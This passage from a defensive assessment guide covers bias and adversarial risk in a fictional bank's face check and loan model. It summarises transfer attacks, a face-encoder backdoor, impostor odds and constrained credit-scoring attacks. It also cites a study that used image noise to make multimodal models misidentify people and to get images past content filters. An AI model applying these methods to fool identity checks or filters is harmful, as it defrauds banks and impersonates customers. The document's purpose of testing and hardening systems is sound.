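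Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under the same conditions. A standard attack computed on the image network ResNet-50 fooled it 99.6% of the time. The same attack fooled VGG-16, a network of the same general type, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 7.5% of the time. One of the stronger attacks fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the vision transformer 46.3% of the time. Some published methods failed to beat older ones in this comparison, so I would not rely on a transfer rate that an attack's inventors measured against weak competing attacks.

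Allowing larger changes to an image may not make attacks much more successful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared attacks on medical images and found that a 16-fold increase in the permitted change raised success against unseen convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

The most relevant figures for the bank's loan model come from *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which tests models on a credit-scoring dataset called LCLD, among others. The table shows the share of the attacked class that each model still classified correctly.

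| Attack computed on | Tested on | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| VIME | XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.2% |
| Random forest | XGBoost | 67.9% | 42.1% |
| VIME | STG | 66.0% | 62.1% |

XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees, while VIME and STG are neural networks. The attack computed on VIME did as much damage to XGBoost as an attack computed on XGBoost itself, but it hardly affected STG. The attack computed on the random forest did less damage to XGBoost than the one computed on VIME, even though the random forest is a more similar kind of model. An assessor can't tell from model type alone whether an attack on one lender's model will work on another's, and has to test it.

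Knowing the target's data helped the attacker a lot. TabPFNv2, another model in these tests, predicts by reading a set of labelled examples alongside each new case. Its accuracy on the attacked class was 59.6% without an attack. It fell to 9.2% when the attacker had the same examples, to 32.6% with other examples from the same source, and to 46.0% with only a tenth of the same examples.

Similar data can also make models vulnerable in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on similar data arrange their features similarly. In their synthetic networks, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98% as these arrangements became more alike.

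Defences can also make models share a weakness. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer attacks on image models hardened by adversarial training. These models classified 48.09% of the images correctly when the attacks were built on ordinary substitute models, but only 13.16% when they were built on other hardened models. If every supplier of face networks used the same hardening method, an attacker could harden a substitute in the same way, and attacks built on it might transfer better to all of them.

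### The PimEyes demonstration

On 22 June 2021, Adversa AI described its attack on PimEyes, which it called Adversarial Octopus. According to SecurityWeek, the search engine's database held more than 900 million images. Adversa uploaded an unaltered photograph of Polyakov, its chief executive, to make sure his face was in the database, and added the noise to a second photograph. PimEyes found the second photograph online and identified him as Elon Musk, although a person would still recognize Polyakov.

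According to Adversa AI, this was a transfer attack. The company computed the noise on several face recognition models at once, and used random noise and blur to make the attack more likely to work on other models. It also kept the change to each pixel small and smoothed the result to make it hard to see. The demonstration was entirely digital, although the company said the same approach could work with physical objects such as sunglasses.

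Adversa did not release the exploit code, saying it was still working with organisations to protect their systems. Neelou told SecurityWeek that the company planned a paper with technical details, but Biometric Update reported that this would have to wait until Adversa had finished defences for its clients. The company's post and the two articles do not identify the substitute models, or give the number of photographs tried or the failure rate. Neelou said that the attack had also worked on other platforms, and that most of the open-source models and online services the company tested were vulnerable, but he gave no figures. One success shows that such an attack is possible, but a bank also needs to know how often it works.

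Even if the attack works as well as Adversa suggests, it only applies to faces. Adversa's post says that it transfers to "any AI application dealing with faces" and mentions banks only because they check identities. The attack works by changing pixels in Polyakov's photograph, so it can't be used on a loan form. Neelou's broader remark about deep learning may still apply to loan models, but only in the sense that they have the same type of weakness. Evidence for that has to come from attacks on models that use tables of data.

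*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) provides such evidence from attacks on two very different models that classify network traffic. At the most effective settings on one dataset, calculated changes fooled both models more often than random changes of the same size, by 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. These results make it likely that the bank's loan model has this type of weakness. They don't show how well an applicant could exploit it, since applicants can't freely alter most of their data.

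### Shared networks and suppliers

A developer with little data often starts from a published "teacher" network. As *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) explains, the developer copies the teacher's architecture and weights into a new "student" model. The developer may then retrain only the last layers for the new task.

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, a 2018 paper by Bolun Wang and others, described an attack that exploits this practice. As *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) summarises it, the attacker alters an image until the network's internal numbers for it resemble those for a chosen target image. The student's last layers then receive nearly the same numbers for both images, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about those layers.

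This works only if the attacker can identify the teacher and the developer has changed little in the copied layers. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) therefore recommends changing those layers considerably as the most effective defence. More recent attacks are designed to work despite such changes. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a public encoder (a network that turns inputs into features) and wants to fool any model built on it, even if that model has been trained further.

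Models that share an encoder can inherit the same weakness even if they perform different tasks. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked widely used image encoders without targeting any particular task. The attack disrupted models that classify images, write captions, search for pictures, outline objects and estimate depth, though all of them take images as input.

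Which component two systems share also matters. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, computed text attacks on pairs of models that accept both text and images, then tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The attacks showed some sign of transferring better to models with the same language network, but sharing an image network made little difference. This makes sense because the attacks were text.

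Many firms pay a supplier such as Amazon for each face comparison instead of running their own face network. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that an outsider can buy the same service, study it legally and prepare faces that match unusually many people. With 5 to 30 login attempts, an impostor using these faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as the system's false match rate would suggest. Success is still rare. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that one of 30 ordinary attempts succeeds is about 0.03%, and 9.5 times that is below 0.3%. But an attacker can try many accounts, and could probably reuse the faces at other firms that buy the same service.

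Results also vary between face networks. The attack in *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) succeeded against 32.63% to 89.27% of its targets on three open-source systems treated as black boxes, and against up to 63.50% on Amazon's service.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, found that face recognition embeddings of people with the same gender or race lie close together in a structured way. They used this structure to generate faces that people saw as clearly different from the target person, but that Amazon's service accepted as that person more than 93% of the time at its default threshold. The attack therefore exploits features that also separate groups, so the security weakness and bias could share a cause. This remains a hypothesis, because the attack's success rate doesn't measure whether the service makes more ordinary matching errors for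 some groups than for others.

### Bias that survives retraining

Retraining can leave old habits in place for a simple reason. Suppose a model computes a score $w \cdot x$ and a function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. For a new training example $x$ with label $y$ (0 or 1), training changes the weights in proportion to

$$(y - \sigma(w \cdot x))\, x.$$

If an input is zero in every new example, retraining doesn't change its weight, so the new model reacts to that input exactly as the original did.

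Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether a bias in an image network persists when the network is adapted to a new task. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the collection, and adapted it to new tasks whose training data contained no such squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors in the adapted models, though the effect was weaker when they retrained all the layers rather than only the last. They then spread yellow squares evenly across the new training data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the problem when they retrained all the layers, but not fully when they retrained only the last.

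They also tested a bias that affects people. They trained a network to judge age from celebrity portraits in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The network was still more likely to call a man old.

Such an association can arise without anyone planting it. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls. When Salman and colleagues adapted this network to CIFAR-10, the resulting models still reacted to those shapes, even though CIFAR-10 has no tennis-ball class. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react to them.

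The yellow square works like the trigger in a backdoor attack. The experiments therefore show that pretrained networks can pass on both a security weakness and a difference between groups, and that retraining only the last layer may remove neither. They are not evidence that the two problems share a cause, because the square and the link between gender and age were separate features in separate networks.

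### The same people refused everywhere

Shared components may also lead many firms to make the same mistake about the same person. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses the term "monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. It shows that this can be harmful even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and conditions don't change unexpectedly. It also describes the worry that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rejects could be locked out of the whole market.

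Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with the ratio

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all models fail the same person})}{\prod_i P(\text{model } i \text{ fails})}.$$

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, we would expect both to wrongly refuse the same 4% of applicants. If they actually both wrongly refuse the same 10%, $H$ is 10/4 = 2.5.

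They trained sets of models on German credit records and US census data. In some sets, every model used the same training examples, and in others, each model used separate examples from the same source. Sharing the examples generally increased $H$ but barely changed the models' error rates, so checking each lender's accuracy separately would miss the problem. Comparing groups could also miss it, because in the census data $H$ stayed near 1 for racial groups but was clearly higher for individuals.

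Sharing a pretrained network had less predictable effects. In tests on celebrity portraits, models built on the image network CLIP shared fewer failures than models trained only on the portraits. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much larger training set kept the models from learning quirks of the portrait collection. Among the models built on CLIP, those with only the last layer retrained failed the same people more often than those with all layers retrained.

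A single supplier can affect hiring at many companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite HireVue's figure that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, rely on its screening software. Whether this harms applicants depends partly on what the software replaces, since human recruiters who share the same prejudices would also reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of people being excluded everywhere. It also discusses the objection that a single algorithm is too easy to game, and concludes that what applicants can do to improve their chances gives reasons both for and against monoculture.

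### What the bank should list

The bank's face check may use the same encoder as other firms' checks, so an assessor should test it with altered photographs that have fooled those checks. The loan model shares no weights with the face check and needs separate attacks. It may still share something with other lenders' models, such as records from the same credit bureau or the software that produces $z$ from an applicant's phone and email provider.

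The inventory should cover data and settings as well as models.

| Component | What to record | Who else may use it | What to test if others report a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face encoder | Supplier, exact version, training data, layers retrained by the bank | Other customers of the supplier | The same altered photographs, and matching errors by group |
| Match threshold | Value, and the data behind the choice | Firms that kept the supplier's default | False match rate by group at the bank's own setting |
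| Loan model | Type, inputs, training date | Perhaps nobody | New attacks on this model, and both approval gaps |
| Repayment records | Sources, missing lenders, definition of default | Lenders that use the same bureau | Whether the same creditworthy people are refused elsewhere |
| Software that produces $z$ | Supplier, version, data sources | Other lenders that buy it | Effect of changing $z$, and its average in each group |

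For each component, the assessor should also note the date and result of the latest test for each failure. If a supplier refuses to disclose which network its product started from, the assessor should enter "unknown" instead of "none", and the bank should test the product for any weakness found in similar products.

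## Testing face recognition for unequal errors and impostor attacks

In the bank's face check, the false match rate measures both bias and security. If it is higher for one group, the system treats members of that group worse and makes them easier to impersonate, even by someone with no technical skill.

### An attack that needs only a face

Training pushes different people's embeddings apart, but not equally far for everyone. If the embeddings of different people are typically closer together in group B than in group A, more such pairs in group B will fall within the match threshold $\epsilon$.

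Suppose an impostor has bought the login details of 20 bank customers and tries each account once, using an ordinary selfie. The selfie shows a live person and hasn't been edited, so software that looks for printed photographs or altered pixels would find nothing. This is an attack on the bank, but it isn't evasion in the sense of an adversarial example, because the impostor hasn't changed the input to mislead the model.

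With a false match rate of $f$ and $n$ accounts, the chance of getting into at least one account is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 500 for group B. An impostor who tries 20 accounts then has a 0.2% chance of getting into at least one account in group A and a 3.9% chance in group B. From the same measurement, an auditor looking for bias would report a 20-fold gap in errors, and a security tester would report that group B's accounts are almost 20 times as easy to break into.

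The formula assumes that each comparison is independent and has the same chance of a false match. Neither holds in practice, because the impostor uses the same face every time and some faces match strangers more often than others. Suppose one impostor in ten has a face that matches 1 in 50 strangers in group B, and the other nine never match anyone. The average rate is still 1 in 500, and the average chance of success over 20 accounts is 3.3%, close to the formula's 3.9%. But that one impostor succeeds 33% of the time. An impostor who picks victims by resemblance will also do better than the formula predicts.

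The relevant rate is the one for pairs of people from the same group, because an impostor will probably choose account holders who look similar. An overall average can hide it. Suppose 90% of the people in a test are from group A and 10% from group B, and the tester pairs them at random. About 81% of the pairs are then within group A, 18% are mixed and only 1% are within group B. If mixed pairs never match, the overall false match rate is

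$$0.81 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{500} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}900}.$$

The supplier could truthfully advertise a rate of about 1 in 10,000, although the rate within group B is 1 in 500.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The bank can lower $\epsilon$ to keep out more impostors, but it will then reject more of its own customers. These rejections are failures to match two photographs of the same person, and NIST calls the rate of this error the false non-match rate. The table gives invented figures for 90,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B who each log in once.

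| Threshold | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | Customers rejected, A | Customers rejected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current one, for everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 900 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Stricter one, for everyone | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Stricter one, for group B only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 (1%) | 500 (5%) |

Applying the stricter threshold to everyone gives group B the protection that group A has now, but the bank rejects 4,000 more customers and the 20-fold gap remains. Applying it only to group B closes the gap with 400 more rejections, all of them in group B. Its members are then as safe from impostors as everyone else, but the system locks them out five times as often.

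Separate thresholds also require the bank to record each customer's group, including for people who don't clearly belong to one. If software instead guessed the group from the selfie, an impostor could try to look like a member of the group with the looser threshold. Guessing from the photograph on file would avoid that problem.

In *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested FaceNet, a widely used face network, on the public photograph collection LFW. For each set of pairs, they chose the threshold that kept false matches to at most 0.1%. When they compared people only with others of the same sex, FaceNet recognised 96.2% of genuine pairs for men but 85.2% for women. When they compared people only within their racial group, it recognised 95.9% for White people, 92.4% for Black people and 85.4% for Asian people. So even with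 the same limit on false matches for both sexes, the system would reject about 15% of genuine pairs for women and 4% for men.

A bank would apply a single threshold to all customers, but according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most studies still tune a separate threshold for each group rather than comparing how many genuine pairs the system accepts at one operational threshold. ISO/IEC 19795-10 now specifies how to measure and report differences between groups. Tests also need to compare false matches, because at the bank's current threshold the system accepts 99% of genuine customers in both groups, and the 20-fold gap is entirely in the false matches.

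### The gaps that NIST measured

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found a similar pattern in many commercial and academic algorithms. False positives, which in one-to-one comparison are false matches, often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negatives often varied by factors below 3. With good application photographs, false positive rates were highest in West African, East African and East Asian people, and lowest in Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China instead had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matter, and makes it unlikely that some groups' faces are harder for every algorithm to tell apart.

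According to the study's summary, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), false positive rates were also higher for women than for men across algorithms and datasets, although this effect was smaller than that of race. Elderly people and children also had higher rates. In American police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates.

NIST's current procedure, described in its *FRTE Demographics*, is close to what a bank needs. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then calculates the rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. To measure false non-matches, it compares medium-quality airport immigration photographs with good portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives an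 overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

These measurements still show wide gaps in false matches. In July 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the worst group's false match rate ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean across groups, depending on the algorithm. For false non-matches, almost all the ratios were between 1 and 2. A bank can look up its supplier's product in NIST's table of individual algorithms, last updated in March 2025.

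How large a gap looks depends on which ratio is used to summarise it. The worse of the bank's two invented rates is 20 times the better one, 4.5 times their geometric mean and 1.9 times their ordinary average. NIST publishes all three ratios. The choice of groups also matters. Corsight AI, a supplier, announced that its false match rates for men and women were equal between Black and White test groups. But Biometric Update also reported that the rate for Corsight's worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

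A large ratio between error rates can still correspond to a small risk. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, illustrates this with a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for White men, but no higher than one in a thousand. The argument is weaker when an attacker can try many accounts. At these rates, 20,000 attempts against each group would produce about 20 successes for Black women's accounts and 2 for White men's, if the impostors resembled their victims in sex and race.

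In the worst cases, the absolute risk is also large. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, quotes a comparison from NIST's 2022 report on summarising these differences. With the threshold set so that an algorithm confuses two Polish men aged 35 to 50 once in 25,000 comparisons, it confuses two Nigerian women aged 65 or older about once in 35. If the comparisons were independent, an impostor trying 20 accounts would have a 0.08% chance of at least one match among the Polish men and a 44% chance among the Nigerian women.

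Better photographs would not remove these gaps. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy and finds them even in pristine images. Their rate differs between groups when an algorithm gives image pairs from one group generally higher similarity scores, which can happen if the training data contain too few people from that group. False non-matches depend much more on the photograph and can increase when dark skin is underexposed, fair skin is overexposed, or the camera is at the wrong height for very tall or short people.

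### When the system searches a whole list

The same formula applies if the bank compares each new customer's selfie with a list of known fraudsters. Each entry on the list adds another chance of a false match, but here a false match harms an innocent customer.

If the list holds 1,000 people from the customer's own group, the invented rates give an honest customer a 9.5% chance of at least one false match in group A and an 86.5% chance in group B. A bank would need a much stricter threshold for such a search than for a login. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so the bank has to test the search itself instead of relying on this calculation.

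In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms on a database of 1.6 million American police photographs and found more false positives for African American women. Not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. A bank choosing a supplier may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get equal treatment.

### Why deliberate attacks need not follow the same pattern

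An attacker can also alter the selfie. Suppose the impostor's embedding starts at distance $d$ from the account holder's, and each unit of change to the pixels moves it up to $k$ closer. To get within the threshold, the impostor needs a change of roughly

$$\frac{d - \epsilon}{k}.$$

If one group's embeddings lie close together, $d$ is small for two people in that group. This causes more ordinary false matches and makes altered selfies more likely to succeed. Both problems would then share a cause in the learned representation, although $k$ can also differ between groups.

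For example, the threshold might be 1.0, and the typical distance between strangers 1.4 in group A and 1.2 in group B. If $k$ is 0.1 for both groups, the attack needs 4 units of change in group A and 2 in group B. If $k$ is only 0.04 in group B, the attack needs 5 units there. Group B then has more ordinary false matches, but a typical impostor in that group has to alter the selfie more. If the change needed differs between groups, that is a robustness bias, and it can't be detected from the false match rate alone.

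### Evidence from Rosenberg and colleagues

Rosenberg and colleagues studied tools that people use to alter their own photographs so that face recognition will misidentify them. These tools perform the same calculation an impostor would, but for privacy. The researchers selected 50 people from LFW for each of four racial labels and two sexes, and made more than 80,000 altered images for 28,700 pairs of source and target.

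FaceNet's embeddings formed separate clusters by race and sex, even though nobody had given the network those labels. Two of its early layers responded strongly to skin tone. Impersonating someone in a different group took a larger change than impersonating someone in the same group. The difference was statistically significant for men, women, Asian people and White people. This agrees with the errors FaceNet made without an attack, since it was also more likely to confuse two people from the same group.

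Ordinary errors poorly predicted which group's altered photographs would succeed most often. FaceNet recognised White people better than Black or Asian people in the same-group test, yet altered photographs of White people had the highest success rate at impersonating their targets. Rosenberg and colleagues found similar trends on four other open-source networks and three commercial services. They suspect that altered photographs of White people transferred better to other systems because the alterations were larger, but that doesn't explain why these photographs also had the highest success rate on FaceNet, the network used to compute the attacks.

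Their paper is also inconsistent about whether minority groups need larger or smaller changes. Its introduction says they need stronger changes, while the overview of its experiments says that impersonation takes smaller ones for these groups. An assessor should therefore not cite the paper as evidence that minorities are generally easier, or harder, to attack.

Another experiment suggests how unequal training data could contribute to vulnerability. The researchers trained small networks on images of 600 people and calculated upper limits on how quickly the output could change when an image changed slightly. These limits were higher when the groups were unequal in size, and also for people in the smaller groups. Too little data could cause both ordinary errors and vulnerability for the same people, although a high upper limit doesn't prove that an attack will succeed.

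### More recent attacks

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked general-purpose models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They used publicly available image models to compute faint noise, which they added to photographs, for example to make the attacked models mistake one person for another. The attacks used only basic techniques more than a decade old. In hundreds of attempts to change identities or get unsuitable images past content filters, success ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. This overall range can't show whether some groups are easier to attack than others.

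Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) state in *DiffAttack* that earlier attacks often fail when the impostor and the target belong to different groups or sexes. Their attack, which uses an image generator to alter the face, succeeded 84.86% of the time on average across four networks and two photograph collections. They don't report rates by group, so it is unclear whether the attack works equally well across groups.

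A tester also needs to try the unaltered photographs first. In their tests, the thresholds were supposed to give a 1% false match rate, but on average 4.31% of the unaltered photographs already matched their targets, and for one network and collection 13.6% did. A 1% threshold is also 100 times looser than the bank's setting for group A, so the bank can't assume that the same attack would succeed 84.86% of the time against its own check. When Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's service, most of their faces passed at the default confidence threshold of 0.8, but at most 13.7% of the pairs exceeded 0.99.

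A group with many ordinary errors may be no easier to attack than others. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, put a backdoor into a face encoder during training, so that thickened eyebrows would trigger a result chosen by the attacker. They tested it with a classifier that assigns faces from the UTKFace collection to racial categories. When the chosen result was "White", the attack succeeded on 99.08% to 99.74% of images from the other four groups. Yet with an encoder that had no backdoor, the classifier correctly classified only 27.92% of ordinary images in the category "Others". This is weak evidence about impostors at a bank, because the attacker had access to the encoder's training and the classifier did not compare identities. Success rates this close to 100% also leave little room for differences between groups.

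*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) tested whether simple changes to a person's appearance flipped the result of an automatic age check, and found more unequal effects. On FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race and sex, beard stubble flipped 24% of results for Indian people, more than for any other group. Lipstick had its largest effect on Black people, flipping 11.4% of results. Eye makeup flipped 4.8% of results for women and 2.4% for men.

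East Asian people had some of the lowest flip rates in these tests, although NIST found that their false match rates were among the highest for many algorithms. The comparison is rough because estimating age and matching identities are different tasks, but it gives banks a reason not to assume that the group with the most false matches will also be the easiest to attack by other means.

These results support a limited version of the shared-cause view. When a network places a group's faces close together, members of that group are easier to confuse by accident and can more easily impersonate one another on purpose. This doesn't explain the higher success of attacks on White faces or the nearly equal success of the backdoor. The link between the false match rate and the unaltered selfie holds by definition, so it isn't evidence that bias and adversarial examples have the same cause.

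### The order of tests for the bank

The bank should test ordinary errors before attacks, because the ordinary false match rate is the baseline for judging an attack's success.

1. **Confirm the version and the threshold.** NIST's Patrick Grother, in slides with data up to 2026, shows large improvements in accuracy over time and warns about the continued use of old algorithms, as Grother puts it, a "legacy algorithm" risk. A supplier's good result for its newest version says little about an older version that the bank still runs.

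2. **Measure false matches by group at the bank's own threshold.** The tester should pair different people of the same sex, age range and ethnic group, and also report combinations such as older Black women. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites research that found larger errors for older African women, which separate averages by age, sex and race could hide.

3. **Measure false non-matches on real selfies.** If one group has more of them, the tester should ask some of the same people to take new selfies in good light. If the gap disappears, the bank should improve its instructions or camera software. Loosening the threshold would let those customers in, but it would also admit more impostors.

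4. **Calculate an impostor's chance of success.** This depends on how many accounts one person can try before the bank notices. A limit of three attempts per account doesn't stop someone from trying 20 accounts once each, so the tester should check for limits per phone or internet connection as well.

5. **Try altered selfies.** The tester should start with glasses and makeup, then use images computed on other face networks. Each impostor should first try the same account with an unaltered selfie. The tester should allow equally large changes for every group, and report attacks within a group separately from attacks across groups.

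6. **Repeat steps 2 to 5 after any change to the threshold or the network.** A new threshold changes both kinds of error and the distance that an altered selfie has to cover.

Small samples can make any of these results unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues found that FaceNet recognised Indian people perfectly, but they tested only 20 pairs of photos and drew no conclusions from them. Even if each pair showed the same person twice, a system that fails on up to about 14% of such pairs would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score.

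False matches are rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more comparisons. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Photographs of 250 people give 31,125 pairs, but each person appears in 249 of them, so one unusual face can distort the result. The tester therefore needs more people, not just more pairs, and should report how many people each group's rate is based on.

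## Testing credit and hiring models for unfair and manipulable decisions

Someone altering a selfie can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, but a loan application has perhaps twenty fields, and the applicant can't make small changes to most of them. The table lists some fields from the fictional bank's form.

| Field | Can the applicant change it? | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
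| Age | No | Identity documents |
| Past defaults | Only by waiting for them to expire | The credit bureau keeps the record |
| Income | Easy to overstate | The bank asks for payslips |
| Debts | Yes, by repaying or moving them | Repayment costs money |
| Loan term | Yes, at no cost | The monthly payment changes too |
| $z$, from phone and email provider | Yes, cheaply | Nothing |

Many other changes are impossible because the fields in an application depend on each other. Ignoring interest, a loan of 12,000 over 36 months has a monthly payment of 333. An attack algorithm that treats every field as a separate number might lower the payment to 200 without changing the amount or term, but no real application could combine those three values. To pay 200 a month on the same amount, the applicant would have to extend the term to 60 months, which may itself lower their score.

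In card fraud detection, attackers control only some raw fields, but the model also uses quantities computed from those fields over time, so one change can alter many inputs. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo et al., 2023) extends adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) so that each change to a raw field also changes everything computed from it.

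### The cheapest permitted change

For a loan model, a realistic attack is the cheapest permitted change that flips a decision. Write $P(x)$ for the set of applications that a person with application $x$ could submit without breaking the links between fields or failing the bank's checks. The cost of the attack is then

$$c(x) = \min_{\substack{x' \in P(x) \\ f(x') = \text{approve}}} \text{cost}(x, x').$$

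A permitted change needn't be honest. It only has to be possible and get past the checks.

Suppose an applicant scores −0.2 under the bank's formula $r + 3z$. Borrowing a phone raises $z$ by 0.1 and the score to 0.1. Paying off 800 of debt might raise $r$ by 0.3 and have the same effect. Borrowing the phone is the cheapest change and costs almost nothing, so $c(x)$ is close to zero. If the bank started checking who owns the phone, the cheapest change would be to repay the debt, which makes the applicant a better risk. The tester should record whether each change improves the applicant's ability to repay or only their score.

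The same search can help honest customers. *PermuteAttack* (2020) uses methods from AI security to validate and explain retail credit scorecards. If the bank tells a refused customer which small change would have led to approval, the customer learns either what to improve or how to cheat.

### Evidence from credit-scoring models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems*, attacked a real bank's scoring system. Standard attack methods generated many altered applications, but all broke the rules of the domain and could not have occurred in practice. The researchers then wrote a search method that followed those rules and found thousands of valid attacks. After they retrained the system on these attacks, the search method failed.

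*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) extended this approach to four datasets, including about 1.2 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. One of its attacks follows the model's slopes, and another is a genetic search, which keeps a pool of altered applications and repeatedly varies the best ones. According to TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), attacks that ignored the constraints failed, while the genetic search succeeded up to 100% of the time in some uses. Cordy explained that a genetic search can score each candidate directly on whether it obeys the constraints, whereas slope-based attacks need a smooth loss function. That requirement is a problem for attacking models built from decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

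TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, compared more than 200 neural networks across five uses in finance, healthcare and security. It attacked them with the method from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which combines gradient-based and genetic search.

The newest results on credit scoring come from Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They trained logistic regressions, simple neural networks and transformers on Lending Club loans, and tested four attacks that could change only the fields applicants control. Three attacks use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to each field affect its output. The fourth, "salt-and-pepper" noise, corrupts fields without using any knowledge of the model. Adversarial training against one gradient-based attack greatly improved resistance to that attack and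 helped against the other two, but helped little against the noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered applications.

An assessor who tests a model only with the attack its developers trained against will therefore overrate it. The weak result against noise is less worrying for fraud than it sounds, because random corruption resembles typing errors more than the changes a cheating applicant would choose. An assessor may also know which fields applicants can change without knowing how hard each change would be.

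Attacks on other financial models also look alarming, but much of the evidence comes from laboratories. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on financial AI into 17 types. They acknowledge that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real financial conditions, and that private datasets make results hard to reproduce. Some of the attacks they consider relevant to banks have been tried only on image collections or, in one case of poisoned retraining data, on artificial two-dimensional data.

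In one card fraud experiment in their survey, input changes computed on a logistic regression cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%, and 94% of the effect carried over to a random forest. But the altered inputs were mathematical mixtures of the original fields. A fraudster can change the amount of a purchase but has no direct way to change these mixtures. Another experiment in the survey was closer to what a customer could do. Altering one or two transactions in a customer's history flipped the model's answer more than 80% of the time, even when the attackers could not see inside the model.

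### Whether to harden the model at all

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for robust models. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z_{\text{acc}}$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only at its usual error rate. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

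$$z_{\text{acc}} = A\,p.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of applications, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the extra cost of training it.

They point out that equal costs are unrealistic for loans. An honest borrower may repay late or under a court order, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If $k$ is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss of accuracy in their model becomes

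$$z_{\text{acc}} = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}.$$

With $k = 10$, the bank could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points. Verifying income or dropping the phone data may be cheaper, and neither requires a robust model. The calculation adds up all mistakes regardless of who suffers them, so the bank needs a separate test for unequal treatment.

### How lenders test for disparate impact

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that such cases rely on statistics and don't require proof of intent to discriminate. Lenders commonly start with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the higher rate. Many compare it with 0.8, a rule of thumb from American guidelines on hiring.

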